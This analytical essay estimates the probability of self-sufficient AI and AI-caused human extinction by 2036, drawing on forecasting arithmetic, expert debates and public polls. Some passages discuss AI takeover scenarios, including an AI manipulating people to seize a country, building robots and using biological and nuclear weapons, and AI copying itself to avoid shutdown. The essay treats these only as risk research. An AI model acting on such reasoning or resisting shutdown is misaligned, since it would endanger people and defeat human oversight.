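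The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between how accurate people in its tournament were on short-range questions and how likely they thought extinction was. Short-range accuracy therefore does little to help us choose between high and low estimates of that risk. Forecasts about the steps towards self-sufficient AI are easier to score. By the end of 2030, anyone will be able to check how many humanoid robots factories made that year and whether a chip plant has run for a month with nobody on site.

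## Working out a ten-year probability

A judge can turn the evidence on software, robots and factories into one probability by asking three questions in order. Will AI be able to do the thinking by the end of 2036? If so, will machines be able to do the physical work? And if they can, will enough of them be running along the supply chain? Call these events *C*, *M* and *D*, and let *R* again mean that robots make AI self-sufficient by the deadline. Then

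P(*R*) = P(*C*) × P(*M* given *C*) × P(*D* given *C* and *M*).

The probability of one development given another can differ from its overall probability. For example, someone might put the chance of fully capable robots at 40% overall but at 60% if AI can already diagnose a failing pump, because such AI could also help design and control the robots.

### Two illustrations

Cotra and Lee gave no odds for the separate steps, so this table uses invented figures for two imaginary judges, one confident that the claim will come true and one sceptical.

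| By the end of 2036 | Confident judge | Sceptical judge | Sceptic's total after adopting only this figure from the confident judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the thinking | 0.85 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
| Machines can do the physical work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Enough machines are running | 0.75 | 0.2 | 7.5% |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.02 | |

The confident judge's total is close to Cotra's "more likely than not", and the sceptic's 2% is consistent with Lee's estimate of less than 10% in twenty years. The two judges disagree mostly about physical work and deployment. Their totals differ about 25-fold, but their figures for the thinking differ less than twofold. If the sceptic kept 0.5 for the thinking but accepted the confident judge's figures for physical work and deployment, the sceptic's total would rise from 2% to 30%.

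The deployment figure depends on when capable machines arrive. Suppose the confident judge thinks that, if they arrive by the deadline, the chance is 50% that they do so by the end of 2030, 30% between 2031 and 2033, and 20% later. If the chances of then building enough in time are 95%, 70% and 30%, the weighted average is about 0.75. Changing the arrival chances to 10%, 20% and 70% lowers it to about 0.45. Late arrival alone therefore can't explain the sceptic's figure of 0.2. The sceptic must also think that factories and mines take longer to build or convert.

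In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she expects companies to deploy AI within a couple of years of it gaining the necessary abilities. She argues that the AI industry sells little that regulators watch closely and that its culture favours new technology. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that part of the work itself. And if the last abilities take several more years to develop, earlier AI systems will already be running much of the supply chain, so companies can swap in the new ones quickly. This last reason is a good one for chip design and factory scheduling, but weaker for a quartz mine, where the new system would also need new machines. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra writes that once AI can learn the necessary skills, running its own production would "mainly be a matter of" spreading it to enough places and building enough machinery for it to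 operate, which Lee would say is most of the work.

The evidence supports an estimate between those of the two judges. Multiplying 0.8 for the thinking, 0.45 for the physical work and one in three for deployment gives 12%. The deployment figure reflects the chance that capable robots may come late. All three inputs are judgements, and anyone who changes one should be able to say why.

### Adding the other routes

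This total must also include the chance that self-copying technology makes AI self-sufficient without robots. Adding the 2% from the earlier example raises the confident judge's total from 51% to 53% and the middle estimate from 12% to 14%, and it doubles the sceptic's total from 2% to 4%. Leaving out this route therefore matters most to people who think robots will be slow to arrive, although those who doubt that factories can grow quickly may also doubt that AI could invent a useful replicator within a few years.

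AI that directs human workers doesn't need a separate term in the calculation. It can only speed up the other routes, and the figures for those routes should already allow for that.

A judge can make a similar mistake within a single step by treating something optional as necessary. For example, AI might not need hands as good as ours if the machines it operates had bigger knobs, as Lee suggested. Before adding a condition, it helps to ask whether AI could manage without it.

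### Steps that rise and fall together

People often estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps had nothing to do with one another. To see how much this matters, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of the three steps has a 90% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

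½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365,

or nearly three times as much. The proper factors are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, because each success makes it likelier that progress is fast.

This is hard to do in one's head. The sceptical judge has to imagine that AI has learned to plan a refinery's maintenance, which seemed only 50% likely, and then ask what else would be different. Forecasters who had expected it would have earned some trust, including about robots. If the sceptic's 0.2 for physical work reflects only how likely capable robots seem today, it is too low for the formula.

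Success at one step can also make another less likely. AI that could clearly replace most workers would give governments a reason to restrict it, and the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came after a run of successes. Anyone who expects such restrictions should lower their probability for deployment, even while raising their probability for physical work.

### Multiplying until nothing is left

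In August 2015, Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces Silver's method, which was to assume that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the contest. Multiplying those chances together gives a 1.6% chance of surviving all six.

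Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, but Silver himself decided that it was. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Raising the chance at each of the six stages from 50% to 70% would have given about 12% (0.7⁶). A candidate who has survived four stages has also shown that his party can't easily stop him, so the later stages should have had better odds than the early ones. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver admitted turning subjective odds into percentages without a statistical model, which made them look more precise than they were. He also said that there was too little data for a model, since the modern nomination process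 goes back only to 1972. Forecasters of self-sufficient AI have no past cases from which to build one.

A better-argued example comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their event is close to full automation, with AI doing nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They require this AI to be in use on a large scale. They multiply ten conditional probabilities:

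| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots are in mass production | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions don't stop the effort (five separate steps) | 38% together |
| All ten | 0.4% |

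Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a method like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". They believe they avoided two errors that could make it unfair: ignoring parallel routes and using probabilities that aren't really conditional. They did take some care, for example by assuming that a world on course for such AI would build chip plants and power stations far faster than today's world does and would face a higher risk of war.

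Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 0.4% still can't be applied to self-sufficient AI. The condition that lowers it most, a running cost below $25 an hour, tests whether machines can compete with human wages. Machines with no people around would only have to produce more than they used up. Without that condition, the remaining probabilities multiply to 2.5%. Some of the reduction from the cost condition does belong in the deployment step, since companies are unlikely to install millions of machines that cost more than the workers they replace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give robots 60%, which is between the two imaginary judges' figures, so their low total doesn't come from unusual pessimism about machines.

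Splitting a step into parts shouldn't by itself change the step's probability. Suppose the confident judge splits physical work into grip, touch, endurance and repair, and feels 80% sure of each. Multiplying the four lowers the estimate for physical work from 80% to 41%, although the judge has learned nothing. Each part would need a conditional probability of about 95% to keep the estimate at 80%. The opposite mistake is to think up ten separate routes, give each 5% because it sounds modest, and add them to get 50%.

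### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might avoid disaster. They describe four. AI might never become extremely powerful, because the science is too hard. People might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that leave us alone. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wanted to destroy us. Disaster requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is

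P(science doesn't stop it) × P(no ban holds) × P(its goals don't protect us) × P(oversight fails),

with each factor conditional on the earlier failures.

If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. They argue that even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must also be more than 75% sure that good goals or oversight would save us if it did, or the total risk will not be below 5%.

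The arithmetic is the same as in the three-step calculation, since "no ban holds" is also a step towards disaster. But someone who sets out the steps to a catastrophe has to show that each one could happen, whereas Cappelen and colleagues want optimists to explain what will save us. That usefully challenges people who dismiss the danger without giving a reason. However, the method overstates the risk if its list of ways to survive is incomplete, and Cappelen and colleagues allow that theirs may be.

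Their results also cover a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful human choice as well as everyone's death. Over only ten years, another important reason humanity might survive is that AI may not yet be advanced enough to cause such a disaster. If a tenth of the 6.25% risk fell before the end of 2036, the ten-year risk would be about 0.6%, and the risk of literal extinction would be lower still.

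The method does show how small disagreements can grow. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does, but this is a slip, because 6,561 is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, less than a threefold difference.

### From self-sufficiency to extinction

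An AI that needs to survive and correctly judges what that takes wouldn't deliberately kill everyone until AI could sustain itself without people. The chance that such an AI does this by the end of 2036 therefore can't be higher than the chance that a self-sufficient AI population exists by then.

This gives a quick check on anyone's numbers. The sceptical judge's ceiling is 4% after adding the self-copying route. If that judge also accepts Hubinger's figure of over 10% for extinction within a decade, other causes must account for more than six percentage points, such as human misuse, an accident, or an AI that miscalculates or doesn't mind ceasing to exist. Someone who can't explain that gap has to lower the extinction estimate or raise the 4% ceiling.

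*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an attack meant to avoid far-fetched technology. An AI of less than godlike intelligence takes power in one country by manipulating people and working with them. It builds a large robotic infrastructure there, then uses biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of robots against the rest of the world. Even in this scenario, the AI has to build robots before it attacks. One country's robots might be enough for the attack but not enough to keep AI running afterwards, unless that country could also replace the quartz from North Carolina and the lithography machines from the Netherlands.

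The confident judge's ceiling of 53% is too high to be much of a guide. To get an estimate, the judge has to multiply it by the chance that AI with deadly goals has escaped human control, and by the chance that it finishes killing everyone before the deadline. If those chances are 20% and 30%, which are also invented figures, the estimate is about 3%. The 30% may be too high, because an AI that became self-sufficient in 2035 would have little more than a year, and the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI in secure control would be in no hurry. So a person can think self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by 2036 and still give extinction by then a low probability.

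### How dates change the risk

Many published estimates of extinction risk have no deadline. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over a century, it would come to about 0.5% a decade. But most of the risk would probably fall in the years after AI becomes capable of killing everyone, so the ten-year figure depends heavily on when a person expects that to happen.

Suppose two people agree that such AI would carry a 10% risk of human extinction within five years of arriving. One gives a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2031, so for that person, arrival by then contributes a 5% risk of extinction by the end of 2036. The other gives a 10% chance of arrival by the same date, which contributes a 1% risk. Their ten-year figures differ fivefold only because they disagree about when the AI will arrive.

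Arrivals after 2031 add a little more, because part of their dangerous period falls before the deadline. In general,

risk by the end of 2036 = sum over years *y* of P(arrival in year *y*) × *r*(years left after *y*),

where *r* is the risk that builds up in the time remaining. If the 10% accumulates evenly over five years, then a further 20% chance of arrival, spread evenly over 2032 to 2036, adds about half a percentage point for every ten points of arrival, or one point in all. The first person's total becomes 6%.

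This calculation assigns the same 10% risk to early and late arrivals, but an early arrival would leave less time to prepare. In an October 2025 interview with Cotra, Wiblin examines the AI companies' plan to switch their AI systems to safety and security work during a "crunch time" when AI is rapidly improving itself. None has promised a particular share of its AI labour for this, and competition might make it very hard to divert any. If the rush raised the risk from an arrival by 2031 to 15%, the first person's estimate would rise from 5% to 7.5% and the second person's from 1% to 1.5%.

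More time helps only if people use it. By 2045 there could be better ways to check an AI system's goals, but a hostile system would probably also have far more robots to take over. So the extra risk from an early arrival is a reasonable guess, but it is much less certain than the effect of the date itself.

### Signs to watch

Near the end of the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier asked what they would expect to see over the next two or three years if the ten-year forecast was on track. Lee would count a rapid rise in humanoid robots against his own view. He said he would also watch what the robots can do and, above all, what they cost to buy and repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

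Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make, and she would like to know whether $100 million could buy one really good hand. If it could, the problem would be price, which usually falls as production grows. If no amount of money could buy one, engineers would still have to discover how to make it. She doesn't mind whether humanoids or specialised machines take over more of the AI supply chain, as long as one of them does.

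How far a sign should move an estimate depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is going to come true than if it isn't. In odds form,

new odds = old odds × P(sign if the claim is true) / P(sign if the claim is false).

Suppose a boom in cheap, durable humanoid robots by the end of 2029 has an 80% chance if AI is on course to be self-sufficient by 2036, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing the boom would quadruple the odds that AI is on course, and not seeing it would divide them by four. The ratios in the next table are also judgements. For simplicity, the starting figures leave out self-copying technology.

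| By the end of 2029 | Odds multiplied by | Sceptic's 2% becomes | Confident judge's 51% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom in cheap, durable humanoids | 4 | 8% | 81% |
| No such boom | ¼ | 0.5% | 21% |
| Tenfold fall in the number of people AI needs | 3 | 6% | 76% |
| A really good hand exists, though at a very high price | 2 | 4% | 68% |
| Robots improve, but companies make few humanoids | ½ | 1% | 34% |

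The humanoid boom gets the largest ratio because Lee, the sceptic in the debate, chose it himself, and because it would be very hard to reach 100 million robots by 2036 without a boom. Robots that companies buy for research or publicity shouldn't count towards it. The number of people AI needs would be the most direct measure, if somebody drew the supply-chain map that Cotra wants. A small fall in that number would be weak evidence either way, since most of the drop may come at the very end.

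News about software will be much more frequent, but by itself it should move these estimates less. Being certain that AI will be able to do the thinking would raise the sceptic's estimate only from 2% to 4%, and the confident judge's only from 51% to 60%. Software news deserves more weight if it also changes what the judge expects of robots. For example, a model that could control an unfamiliar robot in an unfamiliar factory would be evidence about physical work too.

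A judge who sees several of these signs together shouldn't multiply all their ratios, because that can count the same evidence twice. A boom in useful humanoids, for example, already makes good hands and a smaller workforce more likely. Using the full ratios for all three signs would multiply the odds by 24 and take the sceptic from 2% to about 33%, which is too large an increase.

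## How people come to expect extinction soon, late or never

Few people estimate when humans will go extinct by multiplying probabilities, and those who do still have to get the probabilities from somewhere. News, stories, past disappointments and friends' opinions all influence people's estimates. Researchers have studied some of these influences, but they have mostly measured how worried people are and have seldom asked when they expect anything to happen.

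### What the public expects

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of Americans thought this was at least "moderately likely" within 10 years and 22% within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

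The polling company YouGov had recently asked a similar question without a deadline, and 44% of Americans had called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. The two polls offered different answer options, which may explain part of the gap. But the missing deadline probably explains much of it, because Rethink Priorities' own figure more than doubled when the period grew from 10 years to 50.

More recent polls show plenty of concern but don't report when people expect extinction. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's warning. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds as warning of "moderate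 risk", but more than half of them chose one of the two stronger answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

Someone who expects extinction in 2200 could answer such questions the same way as someone who expects it next year. The September polls therefore can't show whether people now expect extinction sooner or later than they did in 2023.

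Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, asked about dates. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. Respondents first said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments. For each one they expected, they then chose a period, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

About 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 9.5% expected them within ten years. Fewer people, 28%, expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, though 13% expected these within ten years. These answers can be consistent, because an AI could escape human control without being able to do physical jobs such as repairing a roof.

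| Who answered | What they said about AI | Time span | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, April 2023 | Extinction at least moderately likely | 10 years | 9% |
| Americans, April 2023 | Extinction at least moderately likely | 50 years | 22% |
| Americans, spring 2023 | Extinction very or somewhat likely | None | 44% |
| Swedes, 2024 | Will lead to uncontrollable superintelligence | 10 years | 9.5% |
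| Swedes, 2024 | Will lead to uncontrollable superintelligence | None | 34% |
| Swedes, 2024 | Will lead to machines that do all jobs | 10 years | 13% |
| Swedes, 2024 | Will lead to machines that do all jobs | None | 28% |
| Americans, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | None reported | 63% |
| Americans, September 2026 | Concerned about a threat to human survival | None | 73% |

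The questions in the American rows differ too much for the figures to show a rise from 9% to 73% in three years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a fairer comparison over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

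### How the question changes the answer

Some changes of wording seem to have little effect on people's estimates of extinction risk. In a 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, some people estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that they would "be wiped out", but their answers did not differ significantly. The median estimates for extinction from any cause were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500.

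The numbers were much less stable. Two earlier online surveys used identical wording and each had more than 200 respondents, but the median answer was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. Those surveys offered a list of probabilities, six of them below 1%. In the 2018 survey, people typed in a number, and only about one in twenty gave a figure between zero and 1% for the next 50 years. Many people who type "1%" probably mean only that something is very unlikely, so their answers shouldn't go into a calculation as though they had distinguished 1% from 0.1%.

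People also name AI more often when a survey lists it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change. When YouGov offered a list of causes the year before, about 17% picked AI, even though people seemed to choose fewer causes. Some people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may worry that it sounds silly.

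An interviewer can ask about timing by naming a year and asking how likely the event is by then, or by naming a probability and asking for the year. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared the two methods for a different event, the arrival of AI that can feel or perceive. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Members of the public who were given fixed years gave median probabilities of 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2078, whereas those asked for the year the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 2050.

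That effect looks large, but estimating along a straight line across a 66-year gap is crude. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two forms of the question. AI Impacts did find a difference in its surveys of AI researchers. Anyone comparing two forecasts should therefore check the form of each question, but not assume that it explains why the forecasts differ.

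People who had to name a year in the study by Dreksler and colleagues also couldn't answer "never", although the typical member of the public gave a 25% chance that such AI would never exist. The Swedish survey, by contrast, may have overcounted "never". Respondents had to choose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", and Fors Connolly and colleagues counted everyone who chose the second as expecting the development "never". By that count, 66% ruled out uncontrollable superintelligence and 72% ruled out machines that do every job. But someone who thought either was unlikely but possible in 200 years might well have chosen "will not".

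This may help explain why American surveys that asked for numbers gave such different results. In 2023, Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reported a median estimate of two years until AI has general intelligence and five until superintelligence. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a pilot in which Americans gave such AI a median 44% chance of arriving by 2027 and 62% by 2037, a much earlier forecast than AI researchers gave. Differences between the countries and in how people understood the terms could also have contributed.

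### What changes people's minds

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His 13-minute talk was followed by a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then by audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

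The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. Those who said they had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs most, by 12 percentage points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest didn't change theirs.

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, so some of the rise may come from answering the same question again, or from wanting to agree with a speaker who had just made his case. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't convince them. Kestin and Soares asked only afterwards how much people had already known, so those impressed by the event may have remembered knowing less than they did. The audience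 was also unusual before the talk, since AI researchers had given a median of 5% for nearly the same outcome in 2023.

Even if the talk caused the whole rise, the rise doesn't show when people expected the disaster. The question had no deadline, included severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone could have raised their estimate from 50% to 70% while expecting the disaster a century later than before.

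In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang directly tested the effect of dates in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no date. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups are good evidence of the messages' effects.

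UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more willing to support limits on automation. Reading any of three messages with different timelines raised concern about unemployment, but only the 2060 version had a significant effect by itself on worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more believable. If the same is true of extinction, a warning about 2028 could persuade fewer people than a warning about 2060, regardless of which date has better evidence. But extinction is much stranger than unemployment, so the result may not apply.

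### Experts and the arguments for danger

People who know a lot about AI don't necessarily know the arguments that it might kill everyone. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, about a tenth of those he invited. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is central to the usual argument that AI would seek power.

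People who knew the ideas of AI safety research tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

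His data also fit another explanation. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from an AI safety fellowship, and people usually apply to such programmes because they are already worried. They would then learn the vocabulary whether or not the arguments had changed their minds. The links were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of −0.23).

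People with other kinds of knowledge may expect later dates. Among the Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly expected it slightly later. The correlation was only 0.14, and people can misjudge how much they know. Still, it is a reason to doubt that learning more about AI would lead everyone to expect disaster sooner.

### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

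If disagreement came mainly from not having heard the other side, a long discussion should reduce it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt at this in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, recommended by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

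The two groups read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

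The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

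Both groups thought there was a roughly 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once AI was much more capable than they were.

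The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction. One reader of the study replied that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, whereas a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. Another answered that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

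The sceptics' record is a reason to listen to them, but superforecasters have underestimated recent progress in AI software. The study shows that two well-informed people can read the same material for weeks and still hold estimates more than a hundredfold apart. It can't settle which group is right, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them because they disagreed.

### Expecting robots to improve like chatbots

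A person who has watched AI go from clumsy paragraphs to research mathematics in a few years might expect robots to advance as quickly. The evidence that people reason this way about AI dates is indirect. The long gap between the two milestones in the AI Impacts surveys may mean that people forget about physical work unless something reminds them. Some sceptics in the institute's study similarly argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm and that many tasks would still require people.

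This mistake makes dates too early for the claim about 2036, because mines and chip factories don't improve as fast as software. Refusing to extend any trend makes dates too late. One of Field's respondents objected that trends cannot be used to predict the future at all, and compared the idea to making money on the stock market.

A reader can check for either error by writing down one date for AI that does all office work and another for robots that can repair a damaged transformer in a storm. If the dates are close together, the reader should have a reason, such as Cotra's view that software is the main thing holding robots back. If they are decades apart, the reader should be able to name the part of the robot that will take so long to develop.

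### Remembering predictions that failed

Failed predictions like Herbert Simon's can make people wary of the next forecast. Another of Field's respondents said a passage about rapid AI progress reminded them of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who projected the growth in computer power forward until chips matched the brain. Remarks like this show that some experts think of past predictions when they judge new ones. They don't show how much this changes the dates those experts expect, though it presumably makes them later.

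How far it should move the date is a question of probability. Suppose there is an 80% chance that your passport is in one of your desk's ten drawers, 8% for each, and a 20% chance that you left it on a train. If you open nine drawers and don't find it, the chance that it is in the desk falls from 80% to 29%, but the chance that it is in the last drawer rises from 8% to 29%.

Decades without human-level AI are like the empty drawers. They make it somewhat less likely that such AI will ever exist, but they can also make it more likely to arrive in the next decade than it seemed at the start. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody knows how many decades AI might take, and AI research has changed a lot since 1965. The failed forecasts are better evidence that confident forecasters underestimate their uncertainty, which is a reason to spread one's probability over more years, both earlier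 and later.

### Vivid scenarios

AI 2027 tells its story almost month by month, with named models and a committee vote. This much detail may make the story seem more likely than the bare statement that AI will take over, although each added detail can only lower the probability that all of it comes true. Psychologists have found this effect with many other subjects, but there is little evidence of it for AI dates.

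Field gave his respondents one of four readings at random. One was from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. He found no significant difference between the readings in how people's views changed. But only 87 people reached that stage, or about 22 per reading. With groups that small, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if people's final answers differed between readings by about a full point on the five-point scale.

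In a much larger study, University of Zurich researchers showed over 10,000 participants different accounts of AI, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as job losses and disinformation.

Neither experiment measured whether a scenario changed the date people expected. If vivid stories do change it, they probably lead people to expect too early a date, because the best-known stories take place within a few years. A vivid failure could have the opposite effect. Someone who has just watched a video of a humanoid robot falling down the stairs may add ten years to their forecast without learning anything about how quickly robots are improving.

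### Trusting one's own side

In YouGov's polling, concern rose by 19 percentage points among American liberals over three years but didn't rise among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same AI progress, so the growing gap is hard to explain by what either knows about the technology. Political leaders and favourite news sources may explain it, though YouGov's figures can't confirm this. Some people may also have changed their political labels. Politico's poll found a smaller divide. In that poll, 17% of each party's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but more of those on the left saw a significant risk.

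Forecasters also pay attention to their own side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative events for both groups was whether their peers changed their minds about the risk. This can be sensible, since a colleague who knows more about robotics and moves a forecast by five years has probably learned something.

People become too confident in a date when they count the same evidence several times. Suppose a respected researcher reads METR's latest report and moves their forecast from 2035 to 2030, and nine friends who trust the researcher do the same without reading it. A newcomer then hears 2030 from ten people and counts ten independent judgements, although only one of them assessed the evidence. The same can happen among sceptics who reassure one another, so trust within a group can push forecasts in either direction.

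People may also misjudge what everyone else thinks. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American respondents to guess what percentage of others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, about twice the share who said so themselves. Respondents may have overestimated other people's fears, or some may have been embarrassed to admit their own.

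### Treating "not soon" as "never"

Among Field's experts, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% therefore agreed with both. They may have thought the risk was worth somebody's attention but not yet their own, or they may not have noticed the tension between the two statements.

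The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics gave an existential catastrophe only a 0.12% chance by 2100, but their median chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years was 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

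The 30% and the 0.12% are for different events, but timing still matters a great deal. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would have fallen before 2100, nearly 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the long-run agreement, noting that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the thousand years. It would be wrong to describe these people as unconcerned about AI or to use their 30% as a warning about the next decade.

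Confusing "not soon" with "never" makes long-range estimates too low. It may do little harm to an estimate for 2036 at first, since 0% and 1% lead to similar decisions. It does more harm when the evidence changes, because in the odds calculation for new signs, a starting probability of zero stays at zero however many humanoid robots factories produce. People who say "never" can check whether they mean "not soon" by giving separate probabilities for 2036, 2056, 2126 and any later time, and seeing whether the last one is above zero.

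People also make the reverse mistake of hearing "possible" as "soon". Someone who reads a headline that most Americans see a risk of AI destroying humanity may think most expect it within a few years, though the poll did not find that.

### Does the date cause the worry, or the worry the date?

People who expect powerful AI soon often worry about it more. The obvious explanation is that a close danger is more frightening than a distant one, but fear could also make the danger seem closer or lead people to read mostly about fast progress. A person's job or friends may also influence both when they expect powerful AI and how much they worry about it.

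Menon and Zhang's experiment seems to count against the obvious explanation, because telling people that AI would take jobs sooner didn't reliably worry them more. However, the messages hardly changed when people expected job losses to happen. An experiment can't show what believing in an early date does to people if they don't believe the date. If a message affects worry only by changing the expected date, the effect of the belief is

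change in worry per year = change in worry / change in expected date.

Suppose a message makes the dates people predict four years earlier on average and raises their worry by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Dividing 0.2 by four gives an estimated increase of 0.05 points for each year earlier. If the message moved dates by only a month, a tiny error in measuring either change could greatly alter the estimate. The estimate would also be wrong if the message frightened people for a reason other than the earlier date, such as by mentioning their own profession.

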